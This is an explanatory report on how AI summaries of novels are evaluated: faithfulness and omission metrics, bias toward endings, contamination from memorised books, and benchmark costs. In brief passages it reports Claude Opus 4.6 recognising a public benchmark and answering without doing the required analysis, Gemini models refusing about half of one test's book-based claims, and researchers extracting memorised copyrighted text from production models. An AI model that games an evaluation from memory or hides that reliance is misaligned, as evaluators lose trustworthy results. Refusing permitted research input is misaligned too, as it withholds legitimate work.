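| Version | Claims | Faithful claims | Faithfulness score | Key events mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 21 | 87.5% | 8 of 10 |
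| Twelve faithful claims repeated in other words | 36 | 33 | 91.7% | 8 of 10 |
| Twelve riskiest claims replaced with vague ones | 24 | 24 | 100% | 4 of 10 |
| Twelve riskiest claims deleted | 12 | 12 | 100% | 4 of 10 |

The twelve riskiest claims include all three false ones, so removing all twelve gives a perfect faithfulness score. The twelve probably also include who committed the murder and why, because motives and twists are easy to get wrong. A vague replacement such as "secrets come to light" is safe because it is true of nearly every murder mystery.

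An evaluator who averaged the last two columns would rank the original (84%) above both versions without the risky claims (70%). Repetition would still raise the average slightly, to 86%.

In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) tested whether common measures detect that a summary is incomplete. They rebuilt summaries of scientific articles one sentence at a time, so that each version was more complete than the last. FActScore, the share of a summary's facts that the source supports, rose in 47% of the steps with one judge model and 38% with another. This isn't a flaw, because FActScore measures faithfulness, but a developer who relied on it alone would have no reason to prefer the complete summary.

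Some checkers ignore omissions by design. In one prompt, *LongNovel* instructs the model not to penalise omissions and to accept a summary that covers only the first half of the text. The model must also count an event as supported if an early passage describes it, even if a later one overturns it. A summary that stopped before the detective solved the case, and reported a faked death as real, could therefore pass. These rules are defensible for a test of hallucinations, but a useless summary can still do well on such a test.

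### Deciding what matters

One long-established answer is the pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau published in 2004. They assumed that no single best summary exists, so their method starts with several people summarising the same text. *A Survey on Neural Network-Based Summarization Methods* (2018) describes the scoring roughly as follows:

1. Annotators split the human summaries, and the summary under test, into small units of content.
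2. Each unit gets a weight equal to the number of human summaries that contain it.
3. The score is the total weight of the units in the tested summary, divided by the highest total that the same number of units could reach.

Suppose four people summarise a mystery. All four mention the murder and the murderer's name, three mention the motive, two mention a false confession, two mention the detective's illness and one mentions a village fair. A model's summary that mentions the murder, the false confession and the fair gets 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The three most-mentioned units would give 4 + 4 + 3 = 11, so the score is 7 ÷ 11, or 0.64.

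This version of the formula also favours shorter summaries. A summary that mentioned only the murder would score 4 ÷ 4, a perfect 1. One fix is to divide instead by the best total for a summary of normal length. The four people mention four units each on average, and the best four units add up to 13. The summary with only the murder would then score 0.31 and the longer one 0.54. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (2019) describes the pyramid score as essentially a measure of recall, which fits this second version better.

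According to *Artemis* (2020), Nenkova and Passonneau observed that the list of units keeps growing as more people write summaries, because people differ about which facts are important. Annotators can also disagree about where one unit ends and the next begins. *QAPyramid* (2024) argues that later attempts to define the units more precisely are still ambiguous, and replaces the units with questions and answers.

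The bigger obstacle for novels is the work of producing human summaries, since someone has to read each new novel in full first. Classics already have plenty of human summaries, but those may be in the models' training data.

Researchers who work with hospital records have an easier option, because clinicians have already written many summaries. *OmitEHR* (2026) uses these to estimate the probability that a clinician would include a given sentence from a patient's record. A separate check determines whether the AI summary states the sentence's content, reflects it indirectly or leaves it out. If the summary leaves out the content of an important sentence, that counts as a possible omission. This would be harder for fiction, because the same event, such as a missed train, can be trivial in one book and decisive in another.

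Once someone has listed the important facts, a program still has to check which ones the summary contains. Karkehabadi and colleagues tried doing this indirectly. They changed one fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" of schools to "two thirds", and measured how much this lowered the probability a language model assigned to the same summary. The probability should fall more if the summary states the fact than if it omits it.

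The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with the fact and one without it. It measured how often the method rated a summary without its fact as more suspicious than one that included it, so guessing would score 50%. The method scored 76% to 83%, depending on the model, compared with 64% for the best alternative tested. But much of this came from sensitivity to wording, and subtracting the effect of paraphrasing the fact reduced the score to between 59% and 62%. The excerpts were also no longer than 3,500 characters, or around 600 words.

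### What did readers of the novels miss?

A more direct method is to ask people who know the book what the summary leaves out. Kim and colleagues sorted the *FABLES* readers' general comments by the kind of problem they described. The table gives the percentage of each model's summaries that received comments about each kind of problem.

| Model | Any omission | Key event missing | Important detail missing | Important character missing | Praised as comprehensive |
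|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 52.0 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4 | 65.4 | 38.5 | 34.6 | 7.7 | 38.5 |
| Mixtral | 65.4 | 38.5 | 38.5 | 23.1 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80.8 | 57.7 | 38.5 | 23.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.6 | 65.4 | 34.6 | 7.7 | 15.4 |

Some omissions are serious. One summary of *She Is a Haunting* never mentioned the three main antagonists. Another summary left out that Carver and Roman are the same person, which the reader called a huge plot point. A reader of *The Guest* complained that the summary left out several tense episodes, including one in which Alex almost drowns and one in which she gets into a club by pretending to be a boy's nanny. Other complaints were about missing themes, such as the novel's recurring images of water, pools and beaches.

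The models rank differently on omissions than on faithfulness. Mixtral had the lowest share of faithful claims, but readers noted omissions in its summaries no more often than in GPT-4's. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had almost the same share of faithful claims, but readers noted omissions clearly more often in GPT-4 Turbo's summaries. Length may be part of the reason, since Mixtral and GPT-4 averaged 27.5 and 26.2 claims per summary, compared with 21.7 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude had the fewest omissions with an average of only 22.9 claims, so it seems to have selected content better.

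Readers also found repetition and vagueness like that in the invented example. One complained that a GPT-4 Turbo summary made many claims about overcoming challenges and insecurities that paraphrased each other, and left out a whole section of the plot. Readers found vague or generic statements in 38.5% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries, 38.5% of Mixtral's, and none of Claude's.

The omission figures are probably too low, because readers wrote free-form comments and could notice a gap without mentioning it. They also combine small gaps with large ones. Claude's percentages for omissions and for praise add up to more than 100, so readers must have called some summaries comprehensive and still named something missing.

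### Can a program list the key facts?

HAMLET, the framework from *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, uses no human readers. It covers 16 novels, most of them published after January 2025. A program splits each novel into chunks of 4,000 tokens, and GPT-4o lists the key facts of each chunk at three levels of detail, called root, branch and leaf. In a chunk about a trial, the root might be that a court convicts an innocent man, the branch that a bribed witness lies, and the leaf the size of the bribe.

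GPT-4o then writes 814 questions about the chunks, half about the plot and half about its deeper meaning. The model under test receives the entire novel with one question and writes a summary that answers it. GPT-4o checks which of the chunk's key facts appear in the summary. The table gives the range for the six main models, all from 2024.

| Level | Facts recalled, questions about meaning | Facts recalled, questions about plot |
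|---|---|---|
| Root | 76–90% | 77–95% |
| Branch | 43–54% | 43–64% |
| Leaf | 11–27% | 15–38% |

The models usually found the main point but left out most of the details, so their leaf scores were low. That may not be a fault, because a good summary is supposed to drop details, and nobody determined how many a skilled human would have kept. Longer answers did not recall noticeably more facts than shorter ones.

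The automatic checks agreed well with the judgments of three graduate students who served as experts. On 600 examples each, GPT-4o matched the experts 98.1% of the time on whether a key fact appeared in an answer, and 91.6% of the time on whether a sentence was faithful. Crowd workers matched them 86.8% and 67.8% of the time. The experts disagreed with about one in ten of GPT-4o's decisions to keep a fact as significant.

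HAMLET achieves this accuracy by checking each answer against a single chunk instead of the whole novel, so a correct statement based on another chapter could count as a hallucination. This might partly explain the finding that sentences unrelated to any key fact were the least faithful, since a true sentence about another chapter would also match none of the chunk's key facts.

The bigger limitation for content selection is that HAMLET gives every chunk its own list of key facts, whether the chunk contains the murder or a quiet dinner. The test measures how well a model can find and report the content of a passage when a question points to it, but not how well the model decides which passages matter, as it must when summarising a whole book.

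One of its comparisons suggests that models can become more faithful by including less. A version of Qwen 2.5 32B trained to reason before answering scored 13 percentage points higher on faithfulness than the ordinary version, but 7 points lower on recall of the key facts.

### Questions in both directions

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongSumEval*, measure both qualities with questions. For coverage, a language model writes 6 to 12 questions about the key information in the source and tries to answer them from the summary alone:

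coverage = questions that the summary answers ÷ all questions

For consistency, their term for faithfulness, the model works the other way round. It writes 4 to 10 questions about the summary, with answers, and then answers the same questions from the source. A program rates how similar each pair of answers is, from 0 to 1, and sets any rating of 0.6 or lower to 0:

consistency = sum of the remaining ratings ÷ number of questions

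If five pairs of answers had ratings of 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, the score would be 2.7 ÷ 5, or 0.54.

A question such as "Who killed the victim?" makes it harder for a summary to score well by being vague or repetitive. "Secrets come to light" doesn't answer the question, and naming the murderer a second time doesn't raise the score.

Nguyen and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings on seven sets of summaries. The table gives Kendall's tau for the five sets with ratings of both qualities. The scores come from the larger of the two models they tried and, for consistency, use exact or partial matching of answers.

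| Source texts | Coverage | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Scientific papers | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Government reports | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Reddit posts | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Patents | 0.74 | 0.80 |

A tau of 0.52 means that, leaving ties aside, scores from the questions agreed with the human ratings on the order of about 76% of pairs. QuestEval, an older question-based method, had a tau of −0.36 for coverage of the same government reports, which is worse than random ordering. But consistency scores for those reports were almost unrelated to the human ratings. The results for scientific papers and government reports also come from only 17 documents each, and none of the sets contains anything as long as a novel.

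The weak point is the choice of questions. Human evaluators found that 92% of the questions covered key information, but only 60% of the sets covered every key aspect a summary should address. A summary can score 100% for coverage and still omit something important that none of the questions covered. The number of questions also matters. For scientific papers, tau was 0.67 with 3 to 6 questions, 0.39 with 9 to 15 and 0.58 with 12 to 18. With only 12 questions for a whole novel, the score would depend heavily on which 12 the model chose.

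Nguyen and colleagues also gave the unanswered questions to a model and asked it to revise its summary. Average coverage of patents rose from 0.55 to 0.77, and consistency rose slightly. For scientific papers, coverage rose from 0.53 to 0.59, but consistency fell from 0.78 to 0.73. The same tool gave the feedback and scored the revisions, so a human reader might find smaller gains.

### Do models favour beginnings or endings?

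Even a summary of the right length can concentrate on one part of a book. Kim and colleagues report that at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much weight to the ending, compared with 7.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's. Both models worked from large chunks, so the researchers suspect a problem with processing long inputs. But these percentages represent about five and two summaries respectively, and readers made the same complaint about Mixtral, which worked from small chunks.

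A much larger comparison supports the same conclusion. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, collected the Wikipedia plot summaries of 150 public-domain novels and had nine models summarise the same books. Another model, GPT-OSS 120B, matched each summary sentence with the chapters it describes. The table gives results for the Wikipedia summaries and for five of the models. Each model's results are averaged over four prompts, two that included the novel's text and two that gave only its title and author. In the last column, 0 is the start of the book and 1 is the end.

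| Summaries by | Length in tokens | Chapters skipped | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia editors | 990 | 22% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,187 | 17% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 696 | 24% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 451 | 29% | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1,257 | 35% | 0.49 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 225 | 43% | 0.55 |

The strongest models skipped about as few chapters as Wikipedia's editors did. Short summaries usually skipped more, but Llama 4 Scout's summaries were the longest and still skipped more than a third of the chapters. Skipping a chapter isn't necessarily a mistake, since Wikipedia's editors skipped more than a fifth of them.

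Most models' summaries were weighted more towards the ending than the human-written ones, and this tendency was stronger in larger models and when the prompt contained the full text. The average shift is small. For GPT-5.4 it is 0.03 of the book, or about one chapter in a novel of average length. But an average doesn't show how the summary's sentences are distributed across the book. Hicke and colleagues found that the human summaries covered the novels fairly evenly, while those by GPT-5.4 and Qwen 2.5 7B had a clear spike in coverage of the last part.

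GPT-OSS 120B matched sentences to chapters imperfectly, with an F1 of about 0.80 against human annotations of four novels. Wikipedia's editors aren't an ideal standard either, since a writer could reasonably give more space to the ending, where the plot is resolved. The spike therefore shows that models select content differently from these editors, but not whether their summaries are worse as a result.

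To look for a cause, the researchers examined the attention of one small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, while it summarised four of the novels. For each summary sentence, they checked whether the chapter receiving the most attention was one the sentence described. This was true for 86% to 95% of sentences about *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters in their version, but only 25% to 33% for *Rookwood*, which has 51. The model may therefore attend to the right chapter less reliably in a long book, though this doesn't explain why endings in particular would benefit.

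When a question asks for details, models seem most likely to miss those in the middle of a book. In HAMLET, recall of these details ("leaf facts") was up to 10 percentage points lower for the middle of a novel than for its beginning or end. The drop was smaller for main points.

#### Position and faithfulness

A document's position in the source can also affect how faithfully a summary reports it, and this effect is difficult to separate from which content the summary selects. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) give the example of a summary with one correct sentence about each of five documents. Any single document supports only one of the five sentences, so the summary seems 20% faithful when checked against that document alone. The researchers therefore matched each sentence with the document that best supported it before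 comparing positions.

On four of their six datasets, models were mostly more faithful to the first and last documents than to those in the middle. Only one dataset had inputs of roughly novel length, with 100 documents totalling about 88,000 words for each summary. On that dataset, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were less faithful to the middle documents, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was more faithful to them. GPT-4o's faithfulness score there was 62.7 when the most relevant documents came first and 84.6 when they came last.

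These curves are rough evidence because MiniCheck, which produced the scores, had a balanced accuracy of only 63% on human-labelled summaries. Errors late in a summary are a separate issue, since its last sentences can describe the beginning of the book.

Wan and colleagues also tried to even out the differences. Telling models to focus on the first or last documents helped somewhat, but models often failed to focus on the middle ones when told to. Hierarchical merging and incremental updating made the summaries less faithful overall. With incremental updating, models tended either to keep the existing summary or to concentrate on the newest document.

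The order of the source text also affects automatic checkers. When GPT-4o judged summaries of several news articles, its balanced accuracy was 52.2% with the articles in their original random order and 60.0% with the most relevant article first. The facts didn't change, so a reliable checker would have given the same verdicts. On chemistry papers, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 57.4% when the most relevant section was in the middle, although moving sections also disrupts a paper's argument.

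Wan and colleagues recommend checking a summary against each document separately and keeping the highest score. This was almost as accurate as using the full text (63.3% compared with 64.1%), and the order of the documents can't affect the score. For a novel, however, this method brings back the problem of evidence spread over several chapters.

### Is there a right selection at all?

All these measures need some standard for what to include, but people want different things from a summary. In an example from Cachola and colleagues, a researcher may want a summary of a vaccine paper to cover the methods, while a family doctor may want the advice for patients. Someone deciding whether to read a murder mystery doesn't want the summary to reveal the murderer, but a student revising for an exam on the book does.

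Twenty volunteers asked questions from their own work and chose between AI summaries of research abstracts. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote both summaries, the volunteers tended to prefer the one written with their background in mind, by odds of about 1.9 to 1. The 95% interval, from 1.0 to 3.4, only just excludes no preference. Automatic measures were almost useless for predicting the choices. Their agreement with the volunteers ranged from −0.18 to 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and measures that took the reader's background into account did no better. The two models used as judges were fairly weak by current standards, so newer ones might do better.

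One approach is to decide first what the summary is for. *BookAsSumQA* builds a network of the facts in a story, generates questions about a chosen aspect and scores a summary by how well it answers them. If the chosen aspect is a romance, a summary isn't marked down for leaving out a war. This makes the standard explicit, but the score applies only to readers who want that aspect. People differ on what a summary should include, so the pyramid method instead gives the most weight to the content they agree on.

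Readers also agree on some of what a summary should include. The same *FABLES* readers judged every model, and they praised 54% of Claude's summaries as comprehensive but only 15% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, a gap that differences in taste can't easily explain. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether a summary of *The Guest* needs the images of water, but probably none would want a plot summary of *She Is a Haunting* that leaves out its main antagonists.

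## Is the model reading the book or remembering it?

A model summarizing a famous novel may draw on memory instead of the text in its prompt, a problem called contamination. This can happen because the model's training data probably included the novel, along with study guides, reviews and encyclopedia articles about it. With a brand-new novel, most of what the model can say has to come from the prompt.

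Contamination is a problem for evaluators because they want to know how a model will handle a book it has never seen, and an accurate summary of *Dracula* is weak evidence of that. Someone who just wants a summary of *Dracula* has no reason to mind if the model has already seen the book in training.

Checkers can also rely on memory. One that knows *The Great Gatsby* can reject a false claim about it without finding the relevant scene. Karpinska and colleagues included the novel in NoCha, their test with pairs of true and false claims. GPT-4o got 73.3% of the *Gatsby* pairs right, compared with 55.3% for recent books, and GPT-4 Turbo got 66.7% and 39.5%. The novel's short length probably explains little of the gap, since the two models got only 59.3% and 43.2% on all books of up to 75,000 tokens. With only 15 *Gatsby* pairs, however, this evidence is suggestive at best.

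If the summariser and the checker were both trained on the same study guide, they may share its mistakes, and the checker would then accept those mistakes in the summary.

### Summaries with and without the text

*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* tested how much the text adds to what a model remembers. The researchers chose 25 classics, from *The Iliad* to *Mrs. Dalloway*, that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost certainly seen in training. In one condition, they gave the model only the title and author and asked it to describe the plot in detail without drawing on film or television versions. In the other, they gave it the full text and told it to ignore anything it already knew about the book.

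Each model wrote five summaries of every book from memory and five from the text. A judge then compared each summary from memory with each summary from the text, which made 25 comparisons per book. The summary from memory scored 1 if it was more complete, −1 if it was less complete and 0 for a tie, so a book's total could range from −25 to 25. Both models judged their own summaries and each other's.

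Summaries written from the full text usually beat those written from memory. The average score over all 25 books was negative, favoring the full text, for every combination of writer and judge, and many books scored below −20. But Gemini's summaries of *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* from memory beat its summaries from the text by 19 to 25 points, while GPT-4.1's summaries of these books from memory lost by 3 to 25 points. Summaries from memory also did better in most combinations for *Ulysses* and in some for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which had a few scores above 20.

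The researchers suspect that the models struggled with the non-linear structure of *Ulysses* and lost track of the middle of *The Count of Monte Cristo*, a book of nearly 600,000 tokens. They also read some of the summaries and generally agreed with the judges. Some of Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete, possibly because Gemini tended to summarize books chapter by chapter and this one has so many. In those cases, the judges may have preferred the summary written from memory only because the other was unfinished.

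The judges were models too, and presumably knew the books. They did not see the text and were asked only which summary was more complete, so they could have counted an invented episode as extra information. The summary from memory also seems to have come first in every comparison, so any preference the judges had for the first or second position would not have cancelled out.

The full-text condition doesn't rule out memory either, because an instruction can't remove what a model learned about *Hamlet* in training. The experiment therefore compares memory alone with memory plus the text. It can't show how well either model would summarise an unfamiliar book.

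### How much of a book do models remember?

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for word-for-word memory of 200 books. Each test took 50 tokens from a book and calculated how likely the model was to continue with exactly the next 50. A passage counted as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%. This is a strict threshold, because to reach it a model has to give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average.

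The table uses a stricter threshold of 1% and gives the share of each book that three of the models had memorised.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

All three models were trained on both books, so a model can train on a book without memorising much of its wording. Llama 3.1 70B had also memorised nearly all of *1984*, but for most of the 200 books it had memorised less than 2% of the text.

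Commercial models can memorize whole books too. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 76.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book almost word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3, 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The conditions differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them. Most of the experiments with copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

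Models seem to remember famous books much better than lesser-known ones. *OWL* (2025) tests whether models can fill in a character's name missing from a passage, and reports high accuracy for books like *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men* but near-zero accuracy for less prominent works.

A low figure doesn't prove that a book is safe to use in a test. A model may be unable to recite a mystery and still know who the murderer is, because reviews and encyclopedias describe plots in their own words. Models can also have memorized more text than they normally output. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), models could reproduce 2.5 to more than 15 times as large a share of the test books after further training.

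### Can evaluators keep memory out?

The usual defence is to choose books published after the model was trained, and at first this works well. Cooper and colleagues ran their test on four books from 2025, too new to be in the Llama models' training data, and found nothing memorised except copyright notices and popular quotations.

But later models may train on books that were new when a test was built. In 2024, Karpinska and colleagues thought that models might already have trained on their books from 2023, but probably not on those from 2024. Four of the six commercial models did better on the newer books and two did worse, so the scores showed no clear difference. A model released in late 2026 could have trained on all of these books, as well as two years of reviews and discussion. If such a model scores higher than earlier models on NoCha or *FABLES*, part of the improvement may come from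 memory.

A new book can also belong to a series. NoCha includes *Ruthless Vows*, the sequel to *Divine Rivals*, and a model whose training data covered the first novel would already have some information about the characters Iris and Roman.

Unpublished writing avoids both problems, provided it doesn't continue a published work. The stories in *Reading Subtext* were unpublished, but all were far shorter than a novel. To use an unpublished novel, researchers would need the author's permission and readers willing to read the whole manuscript. Some of NoCha's readers had received advance copies and could write claims about books that weren't out yet, but this gains only a little time.

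Another idea is to disguise a well-known novel by changing the names, as the ∞Bench benchmark does. When Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from these altered novels, it recognised the originals and identified the changed names. This isn't surprising, since the plot and style stay the same.

*Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) instead inserts invented facts about the characters into Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*. A model can't have memorized these facts. However, the test then covers only the inserted facts, not Balzac's own story, and an inserted fact may be easier to spot than a real plot detail.

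#### Running the test without the book

Evaluators can also measure memory directly by repeating a test without the text. In *FABLES*, GPT-4 Turbo did no better without evidence than a program that flags every claim, which suggests it had learned little about those novels in training.

Control runs without the book's text are easy to misread. In their CLIPPER test, Pham and colleagues gave three small models only the title and author of each book, then tested them on pairs of one true and one false claim. All three models got 0% of the pairs right, compared with 33% to 51% when they had the text, and the researchers concluded that memorisation does not affect performance on the test. But 0% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the models gave both claims in a pair the same answer, or no usable answer. A model that rejects every claim it can't check against the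 text would score 0% even if it knew the book well.

Pham and colleagues also withheld the titles and authors, to test whether models could work out the answer from the wording of a claim. After training, the models got 14% to 25% of pairs right, so they apparently hadn't just learned to recognise how false claims are written.

Du and colleagues filtered the questions in *SagaScale* by having four strong models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, try to answer them without the books. They removed every question that any of the models got right. This eliminated most of the original 11,584 questions, and 1,124 were left after all the filters. On the remaining questions, the best score without the books was 11.7%.

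This filter will become less effective over time. Du and colleagues kept only questions whose answers a model could confirm by searching the web, to make sure the answers were correct. Later models may train on those pages, and on the questions and answers themselves, which are now public.

Karpinska and colleagues point out that a model can fail without the book and still benefit, once it has the text, from having seen the book in training. This is the main weakness of any control run. Someone who read a novel years ago may not remember who inherits the house, but will probably find the right chapter faster than a new reader. A low score without the book therefore doesn't rule out contamination, though a high score is good evidence of it if the answers are hard to guess.

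Sometimes a model's written reasoning shows that it is using memory. *LCM* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally recognised the data in the public benchmark OOLONG and gave correct answers without doing the required analysis. Evaluators can look for this, but a model may also use its memory without mentioning it.

### What copyright prevents

Using new books is the best way to prevent a model from relying on memory, but they are under copyright, so researchers can't publish the texts. Kim and colleagues released all the summaries and annotations in *FABLES* without the novels. Anyone repeating the checker experiment has to buy the books and convert them to plain text. Small differences between the files, such as whether they include the acknowledgements, could change the results.

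Karpinska and colleagues also keep most of NoCha's claims private, partly to stop companies from training on them. The public sample covers only classics, so outsiders can run the test only on the books that models are most likely to remember. They have to rely on the NoCha team to test new models on the rest.

Copyright probably also explains why some models refused parts of the test. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash returned a "prohibited content" error for about 48% of NoCha's claims. Gemini 1.5 Pro completed only 514 of the 1,001 pairs. Both models also rejected two complete short-story collections but accepted the individual stories from them. Because refusals depended on the book, a model's score could depend on which books it accepted.

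Refusals seem to have become less of a problem since then. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79.6% of the *SagaScale* questions correctly when given the whole book, so it must have refused far fewer than half of the questions, even though some of the novels are under copyright.

### What does it cost to keep a test fresh?

To stay useful, a test needs a steady supply of new books, people who have read them, and money to run the models again. According to NoCha's web page, *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, the team added 164 pairs about 13 more books in November 2024 and promised further updates.

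The original 1,001 pairs cost about $3,330 and took two researchers roughly 160 hours each, or 19 minutes per pair between them. At the same rates, the 164 new pairs would have cost about $550 and taken about 52 hours of researcher time. Running the commercial models on the original set cost about $8,000 more. Writing more claims about the same books isn't a good way to save money, because readers found it much harder to think of good pairs after the first 10 to 15 per book.

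An update of this size can reveal only large effects. For a model that gets about half of 164 pairs right, the margin of error is roughly 8 percentage points either way, and probably more because the pairs come from only 13 books. A model may also score lower on the new books because the new claims are harder. Researchers can check this by running older models on the new claims, but companies withdraw models. Ahmed and colleagues noticed in November 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's Claude app, less than a year after its release.

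*FABLES* would be more expensive to keep up to date than NoCha. Once NoCha's claims are written, they can be used to test any model, but the *FABLES* labels apply only to the summaries that readers checked. At $40 a summary, checking one new model's summaries of 26 new books would cost $1,040.
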